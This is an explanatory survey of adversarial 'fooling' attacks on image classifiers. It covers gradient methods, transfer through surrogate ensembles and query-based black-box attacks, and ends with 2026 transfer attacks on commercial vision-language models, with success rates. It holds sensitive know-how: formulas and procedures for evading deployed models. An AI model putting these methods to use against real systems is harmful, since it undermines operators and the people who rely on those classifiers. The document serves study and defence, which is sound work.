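# Making fooling attacks on image classifiers practical

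## What is a fooling attack, and what does a laboratory attack assume?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns a label for it, such as "washing machine" or "stop sign". Modern classifiers are mostly deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to a large collection of labelled photographs. In a fooling attack, someone deliberately constructs an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Such an input is usually called an adversarial example. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies fooling attacks as "evasion attacks", which take place once the model is in use, unlike poisoning attacks, in which someone tampers with the data or the model during training.

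Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term to the literature on deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started with photographs that a network labelled correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The network then gave the photographs almost any other label the researchers chose. One figure shows several unrelated pictures, slightly altered, that were all labelled "ostrich" by AlexNet, a well-known network of the time.

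Definitions have changed since then. NIST's definition requires an adversarial example to be similar to some original sample. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broader definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The broader definition suits practical questions better, since a real attacker doesn't have to start with an ordinary photograph or change it only a little.

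### The classifier as a function

To a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255 (or between 0 and 1 after rescaling). From this list, x, the classifier computes one score per class, and a final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. ImageNet, the photograph collection used for most of the results below, has 1,000 classes.

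The network's weights, written θ, determine how the scores depend on x. Training sets the weights using a loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on image x when the correct class is y. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training lowers the loss using its gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes.

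The same computation, continued back one more stage, gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL. It has 150,528 entries, one for each pixel value. Anyone who has the model can compute this gradient with a single backward pass through the network.

A fooling attack reverses training by leaving θ fixed and changing x to raise the loss. The change is called the perturbation, δ, and the classifier receives x + δ. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of δ, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat and claim success. Usually ε caps how much any single pixel value may change (L∞). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also covers attacks that limit the straight-line distance between the original and changed images (L2) or the number of values that change (L0).

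*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for measuring changes to an image with L∞. Digital images often store 8 bits per value and discard detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to differences smaller than that. Published experiments mostly allow larger changes, though these are often still hard to see.

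An untargeted attack tries to make the classifier give any wrong answer, while a targeted attack, which is harder, tries to make it give a particular one. The distinction matters a lot on ImageNet, which has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives this example and therefore also uses an attack that targets the class the network considers least likely for each image.

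The original attack of Szegedy and colleagues was also targeted. They looked for the shortest δ, in straight-line distance, that made the classifier assign a chosen label to x + δ while keeping every pixel value in range. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser that balanced a short δ against a low loss for the chosen label. For every network and sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original, but the procedure was slow.

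### One step, then many

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the adversarial example, and sign(·) replaces each gradient entry with +1 if raising that pixel value raises the loss, or −1 if raising it lowers the loss. So every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss.

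On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger "maxout" network to 89.4%. A quarter of the scale is a noticeable change, but Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by saying that the digits are practically black and white and that people still read them without difficulty.

ImageNet is a harder test. Kurakin and colleagues ran the method on all 50,000 validation images against Inception v3, and even the smallest budgets halved the share of images for which the network's first answer was correct. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of around 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. A budget sixteen times larger hardly helps the attacker, as one would expect if the gradient at x is a poor guide to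 the loss some distance from x.

The remedy is to take small steps and to recompute the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

In this formula, xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. The projection Π resets any pixel value that is more than ε from its original, or outside the range of a valid image, to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 out of 255 per step, which meant twenty steps at a budget of 16. For a targeted attack, they replaced y with the chosen class and subtracted the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that class. At budgets below 48, repeated steps caused more errors than a single step, and targeting the least likely class caused the classifier to mislabel most images it had previously classified correctly, even when ε was fairly small.

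*AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2020) reports results for both methods at the same budget, 0.07 on a 0–1 scale. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the single step changed the network's label for 92.82% of test images and the repeated step for 99%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 88.55% and 100%. These are untargeted success rates, which count any change of label.

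The repeated method is now called projected gradient descent, or PGD, mostly because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The paper treats a fooling attack as the problem of finding the δ within the budget that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y). Adversarial training, in which the network learns from examples built against it, adds an outer minimisation over θ. The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, so PGD could often have stopped at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The claim is empirical and does not rule out isolated higher peaks, but it explains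 why PGD became the default yardstick.

None of these methods is guaranteed to fool the classifier on a given image, so researchers summarize results with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget.

### Why invisible changes add up

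To explain how a change that nobody can see can have such an effect, Goodfellow and colleagues start with the simplest possible classifier, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, s = w·x. A perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ. To raise the score as far as the budget ε allows, the attacker increases each pixel value by ε where its weight is positive and decreases it by ε where its weight is negative, so that δ = ε · sign(w). None of these changes cancel out, so the total shift is ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of pixel values.

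With 150,528 pixel values, weights of size 0.001 and a budget of 2/255, this gives

(2/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.18

although each value on its own contributes less than 0.00001. To see what 1.18 amounts to, suppose that s is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, and that the attacker reverses the signs in order to shrink it. The softmax turns a lead into odds by exponentiating, so the shift divides the odds by about 3.3. A classifier that gave the right class 75% and the rival 25% would now narrowly favour the rival.

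Random noise of the same strength has much less effect. If every value moves up or down by 2/255 with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.001 × (2/255) × √150,528, or about 0.003, nearly 400 times smaller than the attack's. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast with handwritten digits. Classifiers still labelled digits correctly about half of the time under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but never correctly labelled adversarial examples with roughly a sixteenth of that distortion.

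The size of the shift depends heavily on the number of inputs. With weights of the same size, a 32 by 32 colour image would give a shift of only 0.024. Weights need not stay the same size as images grow, so this calculation doesn't establish a general rule about resolution. It does show that a classifier can be very sensitive to a change in all its inputs together even when it is quite insensitive to each one.

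This is exact for a linear classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied the formula with ε = 0.25 to one that separated threes from sevens, its error rose from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that the same explanation holds for deep networks, because designers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the explanation as generally accepted by then.

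Three years later, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so it is possible to compute where along a line one linear piece ends and the next begins. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its fast-gradient adversarial example would lie on the same piece. They did not, and the path between them crossed significantly more pieces than a path in a random direction. So a deep network is not linear over the distances that matter. This fits with the gain from repeated steps, because on a linear function the first step would already be the best one. But the slope may change little from one piece to the next, so the finding is stronger evidence against strict linearity than against the idea that many small, aligned changes add up.

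### Images that resemble nothing

The attacks described so far start with an ordinary photograph and stay close to it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that an attack can also start without one. They randomly altered a collection of images and, for each class, kept the image that the network assigned to that class with the highest confidence. For handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that look like television static but that the network classified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence.

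ImageNet was harder. When the pixels varied independently, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though 45 classes reached 99%. The median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds when a small auxiliary network drew the images, because that favours regular patterns such as stripes and repetition. A person would not recognise most of the results, but some make some sense once one knows the label. For example, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons.

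Nguyen and colleagues favour an explanation other than the adding-up of small changes. A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and those boundaries divide the entire space of possible images, nearly all of which look unlike any photograph ever taken. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "starfish" region, far from any boundary, but also far from every real photograph of a starfish. A small perturbation, by contrast, pushes a real image across a nearby boundary.

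They also tried to prevent fooling by retraining each network with such images in a class of their own. Fifteen rounds did not make the digit network harder to fool. On ImageNet, one round lowered the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, probably because regular computer-drawn patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

Ding and colleagues use "adversarial" only for altered images that look authentic and call noise-like ones "fooling images". Both are adversarial examples under the broad definition, but they suit different attackers. An attacker whose picture has to pass as normal can't use a patch of static, but static may be enough for someone alone in front of a face-recognition camera.

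### What the laboratory attack takes for granted

Most of the assumptions behind a standard experiment are visible in the formula for projected gradient descent.

The formula contains ∇ₓL, so the attacker must know the gradients, and therefore the weights, which is called white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients and at best sees what the model returns for a given input. Ding and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. A company that offers classification over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers, so an attacker cannot use the formula as written.

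The attack also applies the formula repeatedly, running the model each time. For a researcher with a copy of the model, these runs are practically free. Against a remote service, each run is a query (one input submitted and one output returned), and the operator can charge for queries, limit them, or suspend an account that sends thousands of nearly identical pictures.

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what access attackers get. Outsiders could generally either query the model and see its outputs or not reach it at all. The researchers conclude that research tends to assume attackers can do more than they can in practice, and in particular that many black-box attacks assume more queries than real systems allow. The respondents were unpaid volunteers recruited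 through social media, online communities and the researchers' own contacts, so the survey is a better guide to which kinds of access exist than to how common each is. Operators still have reason for concern, because all six types of attack in the survey, including evasion, were possible in some of the companies, and some attacks need few queries.

A laboratory attack also assumes that the classifier receives x + δ exactly as the attacker computed it. Kurakin and colleagues observed in 2016 that all earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks had relied on feeding numbers straight into the model. Robots, surveillance systems and phone apps take their input from a camera, so an attacker can't control individual pixels. Uploading a file gives the attacker more control, but websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, which can change pixel values by more than the whole perturbation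 budget.

The gradient is computed for one particular image x, so the attacker needs that image, and time to work on it, before the classifier receives it. This is easy for someone who uploads their own file, but it is a serious obstacle to attacking a live camera, where each new frame is replaced within a fraction of a second.

The standard experiment has no detector, a separate test that tries to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images, but an operator can add one. The formula therefore includes no penalty for perturbations that a machine could easily detect. *Making Deep Neural Network Fooling Practical*, a paper from the 2018 IEEE International Conference on Image Processing (ICIP), addressed both this problem and inexact delivery. It argued that an adversarial example is of practical use only if it is both robust to distortion and undetectable.

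The last assumption, which is not part of the formula, is that an attack succeeds once the label changes. In a product, the label is one signal among several. The first limitation of the field listed in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) is that researchers tend to attack stand-alone models, while a real adversary has to get past the whole system. Other code may crop the image beforehand, compare the answer with the previous video frame, or pass doubtful cases to a person. The wider system can also help an attacker. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) reports that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples, and Gilmer and colleagues regard an easier route to the same goal as a sign that the laboratory game leaves out something about the system's security.

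All six assumptions favour the attacker, but the perturbation budget restricts what the attacker can do. It is a proxy for the requirement that people not notice the change, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that few real situations impose that requirement. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture, put a large border around it or film it off a television screen. Viewers notice these changes but don't mind, because they also want the stream to get past the filter.

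## Can an attacker fool a classifier without seeing inside it?

An attacker who has no access to a target classifier's weights can use a surrogate, a model they can inspect. They compute an adversarial example on the surrogate with ordinary white-box methods, then submit the image to the target. If the target also misclassifies the image, the adversarial example has transferred.

Szegedy and colleagues noticed transfer in 2013, when images of digits they had altered to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on a different set of images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that between a few percent and almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the surrogate, the target and the data.

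### Training a copy from the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained their surrogate on images labeled by the target. Their attacker knows nothing about the target's design or training data and sees only the label it returns for each image, not the probabilities.

With unlimited queries, the attacker could copy the target by submitting every possible image. Random noise is no substitute for that: surrogates trained on labelled noise failed to learn, probably because noise is so unlike the images that the target normally handles. Papernot and colleagues therefore started with a small set of realistic images and let it grow. The attacker submits the images, records the labels and trains the surrogate on them. Each image x then gives rise to a new one:

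x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

Here c is the label that the target returned for x, F_c is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but here the attacker uses it to choose the next queries. It moves each image in a direction where the surrogate's output changes quickly and a new label gives the most information about the target's boundaries. The attacker submits the new images, retrains the surrogate and repeats the process, doubling the set each time.

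The main test was against MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on its customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and, 36 hours later, could query a classifier that was 94.97% accurate and whose design they didn't know. Then, acting as attackers, they trained two surrogates, one starting from 150 other MNIST digits and the other from 100 digits they wrote on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the surrogates labelled only 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits correctly, respectively. Even so, when the researchers used the surrogates to create attack images by the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the images from the first and 78.72% from the second.

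A surrogate can therefore be useful even if it is quite a poor classifier. This also held for a traffic-sign classifier that the researchers trained on their own machine. Adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least about as well as those from surrogates with 71.42% accuracy.

The surrogate's design seems to matter more than Papernot and colleagues suggest. They tried nine designs against a digit classifier and described the effect as limited, but the transfer rate ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% and was highest when the surrogate had the same design as the target.

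They also attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, as the surrogate. The error rates were 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google. These figures were striking in 2016, but the conditions favoured the attacker. A budget of 0.3 is nearly a third of the full brightness range, and the researchers had created the hosted models for their own accounts. The method also needs many queries, since doubling 100 images six times makes 6,400. Papernot and colleagues reduced this by extending only a fixed number of randomly chosen images in the later rounds. An attacker who can make thousands of queries can also use them to search for an adversarial example directly on the target, without a surrogate.

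### Why a chosen error is harder to transfer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, used networks that anyone can download instead of copying the target. They chose five ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They built adversarial examples on one network at a time and tested them on the other four.

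Untargeted attacks transferred well. The second network mislabelled between 61% and 95% of the images, depending on the pair. For the targeted attacks, the researchers chose a label for each photograph that was far in meaning from the true one. The surrogate returned the chosen label every time, but no other network did so for more than 4% of the images.

The perturbations in these tests were large. The root mean square change, a measure of the typical change per pixel value, was about 23 on the 0–255 scale. Changes below 2 were enough to fool the surrogate but transferred poorly.

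To find out why, Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels that each network gave to altered versions of it. The map was a flat slice through the space of images, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. Each network gave the correct label only within a limited patch around the photograph, and this patch had much the same outline for all five networks. Far outside it, the networks gave different labels from one another.

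An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the patch, and a change that does this on one network often works on another. A targeted attack has to reach a particular region outside the patch, and that region may lie somewhere else on the next network. The slice may not include the region at all, since no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels anywhere on it. VGG-16's patch also had a small hole that the other networks lacked. An adversarial example inside that hole fools only VGG-16, which may partly explain why small perturbations transfer badly. This is mostly an illustration from one photograph, but it fits the success rates.

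At the same image, the gradients of the five networks were almost at right angles to one another, which is harder to explain. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to perturbations that line up with the models' weights, but Liu and colleagues conclude that this explanation does not hold for large ImageNet networks. Papernot and colleagues did find correlated gradients, but their surrogates had learned from labels the target produced.

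### Attacking several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image which fools several networks is more likely to fool one more. They therefore optimised a single image against an ensemble, a group of surrogates whose outputs the attacker combines. For a targeted attack with k surrogates, the attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

−log( α₁J₁(x′) + α₂J₂(x′) + … + αₖJₖ(x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′)

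In this objective, Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the target label, and the weights αᵢ add up to one. The distance d measures how far x′ is from the original image x, and λ (unrelated to the step size above) sets how much that distance counts. In the experiments, the weights were equal and λ was zero, so the optimiser's step size controlled how much the image changed.

With four equally weighted surrogates, a perturbation that exploits a quirk of only one network can raise the average probability of the target label to 0.25 at most. To lower the loss further, it has to work on other networks too, but not necessarily on all of them. If three networks give the target label a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29. This explains why each surrogate in the ensemble returned the target label for only 63% to 99% of the images.

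Liu and colleagues held out each of the five networks in turn and attacked the other four. The held-out network returned the target label for 38% to 46% of the images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. Each held-out ResNet had two close relatives among the surrogates, which may explain some of the difference. The typical change rose to about 30, but larger changes alone had not helped attacks that used a single surrogate. With untargeted attacks on the ensemble, the held-out network classified at most 6% of the images correctly, and the typical change was only about 17.

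The researchers then submitted the 100 original photographs and 400 adversarial examples to Clarifai, a commercial classification service. They did not know its model or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Of the adversarial examples, 200 were targeted and 200 were not. The researchers made half of each group using VGG-16 alone and half using an ensemble of four networks.

Most of the untargeted images fooled Clarifai. It gave labels unrelated to the true one to 57% of the targeted images built on VGG-16 and 76% of those built on the ensemble. It gave labels close to the target to only 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images. In one successful case, Clarifai labelled a photograph of rose hips "Buddha", "gold" and "temple" when the target was "stupa", a Buddhist monument. Clarifai's set of labels did not match the set the targets came from, so Liu and colleagues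 had to judge by eye whether a label was close enough. The 18% is therefore a rough figure, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the ensemble helped.

Randomly changing the input serves a similar purpose without requiring more models. At each step, the attacker makes several altered copies of the current image, for example by resizing, padding or brightening it, and averages their gradients. A pixel pattern that fools the surrogate only at one exact position or brightness contributes little to the average. The averaged gradient therefore depends less on the surrogate's details, and the resulting image is more likely to fool another model.

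### When the surrogate differs from the target

Liu and colleagues' five networks were all trained on ImageNet. A real attacker may not know what data the target was trained on. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) measured how a wrong guess affects the attack's success. DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance (the proportions of the classes in the training data). The surrogate and target can match or differ in each, which makes eight cases. Outside the white-box case, attackers do not know which case applies.

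The researchers collected photographs for three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they gathered one set through Bing and another through Google. They trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet and VGG) on each set with four class balances, from 50:50 to 20:80, which gave 72 classifiers. They ran seven published attacks on every pairing of surrogate and target within a task, and also tried six crude edits, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. There were 12,960 tests in total.

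Architecture made the clearest difference. The attacks did much better when surrogate and target had the same architecture, and Alecci and colleagues call them "almost unsuccessful" when the architectures differed. The best of the seven attacks was designed for transfer and makes the perturbation less sensitive to shifts of the image. The researchers compared every published attack with every crude edit, and the crude edit won 79 to 101 of the 336 comparisons per task, mostly when the architectures differed. The black square was the most effective edit, but it also altered the picture the most.

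Class balance in the target's training data also mattered. If the target had trained on four times as many women as men, the shift-tolerant attack could reliably make it label a man as a woman, but making it label a woman as a man was very difficult. Alecci and colleagues note that classifiers for malware and hate speech also train on very unequal classes. An attacker would then find it easier to make a rare kind of item pass as a common one than the reverse.

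The evidence on data sources is weaker. In the most unequal setting, swapping Bing for Google made little visible difference for cats and dogs. For men and women, attacks built on Bing-trained surrogates worked better against Google-trained targets than attacks in the other direction, but the Google-trained classifiers were also less accurate. The same pattern held across the three tasks, with attacks transferring worst to the most accurate classifiers.

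*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) used surrogates trained on ImageNet to attack classifiers for other kinds of images. It reports that using four surrogates instead of one helped here too. With the basic version of the four-surrogate attack and a budget of 10 out of 255, accuracy under attack was 29.15% on images of bird species but still 85.85% on house numbers, which look much less like ImageNet photographs.

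The poor transfer between architectures in the DUMB study seems to conflict with the 61% to 95% that Liu and colleagues found. One possible reason is that ImageNet has many similar classes, so a slightly altered image easily ends up in the wrong one, while a classifier that separates cats from dogs has only one wrong answer. But this is a guess, because the studies also used different attacks and different limits on distortion. The DUMB study also can't show how well a chosen error transfers when there are many possible errors, because with two classes any error gives the other class. It also allowed quite visible changes to the images.

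### Models that describe images

Several papers from 2026 test transfer on vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and reply in text. In a typical design, an image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called features, and a language model writes the reply from those features and the request.

Such a model has no fixed list of labels, so there is no "ostrich" probability for an attacker to raise. Instead, the attacker picks a second image that shows what the model should describe, and changes the first image until its features resemble those of the second. With surrogate encoders f₁ to f_M, the attacker minimises

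D₁( f₁(x + δ), f₁(x_target) ) + … + D_M( f_M(x + δ), f_M(x_target) )

while keeping every entry of δ within the budget ε. Each Dₘ measures how different two sets of features are. The idea is the same as in Liu and colleagues' ensemble, with features in place of label probabilities. The surrogates are often versions of CLIP, a published model trained to match images with captions. Many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar encoder, although the makers of commercial models seldom say what theirs use.

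Success is also harder to define than with a classifier, whose label either matches the target or doesn't. A description can match partly, so someone has to decide how close a match counts as success.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked five surrogates together, three of them versions of CLIP. Their method compares whole images and also matches groups of small patches, so that details count as well as the overall subject. No pixel value could change by more than 16 out of 255. The typical change was therefore at most 16, compared with 23 to 31 in Liu and colleagues' targeted images.

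The researchers paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 randomly drawn target images. They asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph in at most 25 words, and the same model described the target image. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored the similarity of the two descriptions, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives the success rates from August 2026 and those of two earlier attacks that used the same surrogates and budget.

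| Target model | Jia and colleagues | MPCAttack | M-Attack-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 31.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% | 55.3% |
| Average | 66.7% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

The average is 21.5 percentage points above that of MPCAttack, the stronger of the two earlier methods. Most of the gain comes from the three GPT models, while the gain on Claude Opus 5 is only 7.3 points.

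The scoring leaves some doubt, since a description that mixes the two images might still reach the 0.5 threshold. But unrelated descriptions must rarely reach it, because the weakest attack in the comparison succeeded in only 0.1% of cases on six slightly older commercial models. The new method averaged 75.0% on those six, but Jia and colleagues had also used them to choose the attack's settings. The 66.7% on the five newer models is therefore probably the better estimate of its success on an unfamiliar target.

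They also removed parts of the attack one at a time and retested it on 100 image pairs. The full version succeeded in 85.5% of cases across the six older models. Removing the random changes to brightness and colour reduced the rate to 67.5%, the largest drop from any single removal. Giving all surrogates equal weight, instead of adjusting the weights during the attack, reduced it from 85.5% to 80.0%. All three methods did better on these 100 pairs than on the full thousand, so only the differences between versions are informative.

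The number of surrogates can matter even more. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used three versions of CLIP as surrogates, with the same budget of 16 and much the same scoring. Their attack succeeded 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. With only one surrogate, the rates fell to 6%, 23% and 14%.

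More elaborate optimisation on the surrogate doesn't always make attacks transfer better. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, studied attacks that alter both an image and its caption so that a search system no longer matches them. More complicated losses mostly raised success on the surrogate, with little or no gain in transfer. Removing one stage of the usual procedure made the attacks faster and more transferable.

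The same attack can also have very different success rates on different models. Across the 15 models that Yuan and colleagues tested, success ranged from 28.0% on Gemma 3 27B to 87.1% on GLM-4.6V. The figure for Gemma may be too high, because attacks that almost never succeeded on the other models still had success rates of 9% to 16% on it. Letting a model reason before answering changed the rate only slightly, from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the visual information before the reasoning starts, so the model has only corrupted information to reason from.

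Attacks can also become less effective as new models appear. The paper on M-Attack, a 2025 method, claims in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Yuan and colleagues reran the attack on GPT-5.4, it succeeded 23.4% of the time, although the two figures may use different definitions of success.

An experiment that gave the attacker more access produced an even lower success rate. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) computed perturbations on the target's own image encoder, so this was a white-box attack and didn't test transfer. With a budget of 0.05 on a 0–1 scale, or about 13 out of 255, their targeted attack succeeded in 41.15% of cases on Granite-Vision but only 2.0% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi's rate was still only 1.6% with four times the budget, so perturbation size was evidently not the obstacle,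 and a different method might do better. Phi was also the hardest of the four models to fool with untargeted attacks, but only slightly. Over the same range of budgets, it described 93% to 97% of the altered images as something other than what they showed, compared with 94% to almost 100% for the other three.

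## How many queries does it take to fool a model through its interface?

An adversarial example built on a surrogate may fail on the target, and the attacker then learns little about how to improve it. An attacker who can submit images and see the results can instead search on the target itself. The obstacle is the number of queries this takes. In *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) put practical limits at a few hundred to a few thousand queries.

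### What the interface reveals

The speed of the search depends on what the service returns. If it returns the probability of every class, the attacker can measure the effect of a perturbation even when the label stays the same. For example, a perturbation that lowers "washing machine" from 75% to 74.9% is worth keeping. Attacks that use these probabilities are called score-based.

Some services return scores for only the top few classes, which mainly hinders targeted attacks. An attacker who wants a photograph of a washing machine to be labeled "ostrich" has no score to raise, because "ostrich" will not be among the top five labels. Other services, such as photo-tagging apps, return labels without scores. The attacker then learns something only when a label changes, and most small changes to the image leave the labels the same.

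In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues turned these cases into three threat models, which describe what an attacker can see and do. In the query-limited model, the attacker sees all the probabilities but can make only a limited number of queries. In the partial-information model, the attacker sees scores for only the top k classes. In the label-only model, the attacker sees only the top k labels, in order. Their main experiments on the last two models used k = 1, the hardest case.

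### Estimating a gradient from scores

Projected gradient descent needs the gradient ∇ₓL. An attacker who sees the probabilities can calculate the loss L for any image they submit, and can therefore estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time:

gᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here h is a small number, and eᵢ is an image-sized list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each pixel value takes two queries, so a single gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image takes 2 × 150,528 = 301,056 queries. Twenty steps of projected gradient descent would take more than six million. Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries for one of its classifiers. At that price, one gradient would have cost about $720 and twenty steps about $14,500.

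They used a cheaper estimator called natural evolution strategies, or NES, which changes all the pixel values at once. The attacker draws n random directions u₁ to uₙ, each a list of 150,528 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and calculates

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

where σ is a small step size. If the loss rises along uᵢ, the bracket is positive and uᵢ pulls the estimate towards itself. If the loss falls, uᵢ pushes the estimate the other way. Each direction takes two queries, one forwards and one backwards, so 50 directions take 100 queries, about 3,000 times fewer than the pixel-by-pixel method. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent with ĝ in place of the true gradient.

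For small σ, the estimate equals the true gradient on average, but any single estimate is inaccurate because it combines only 50 random directions in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The cosine of the angle between ĝ and the true gradient is typically about √(50 / 150,528), or 0.018, so the two are about 89 degrees apart, or nearly perpendicular.

The linear classifier from the first section shows why such a poor estimate is still useful. With weights of equal size and a budget of 2/255, a step along the signs of the true gradient shifted the score by 1.18. The estimate gets only about 50.7% of the signs right, so a step of the same size along its signs shifts the score by about 0.017. That is 70 times less, but it is more than five times the typical effect of random noise and almost always in the right direction. Over many steps with fresh random directions, the errors partly cancel. If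 the gradient stayed the same, averaging 115 such estimates would raise the cosine similarity with the true gradient to about 0.2.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, choosing a random target class for each and changing no pixel value by more than 0.05 on a 0–1 scale. The attack succeeded for 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is about 2% of the 536,406 queries needed to estimate a single gradient pixel by pixel at Inception v3's image size.

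### When scores are incomplete or missing

For the partial-information model, Ilyas and colleagues start the attack from a photograph of the target class, such as a dog, instead of the original photograph, so that "dog" and its score already appear in the output. The attack then alternates between two steps. The first moves the pixel values as close to those of the original as it can without losing "dog" from the returned labels. The second uses NES to raise the score for "dog" again, so that the pixels can move closer still. The attack ends when the image is within the budget of the original and "dog" is the top label. It succeeded for 93.6% of the photographs, with a median of 49,624 queries.

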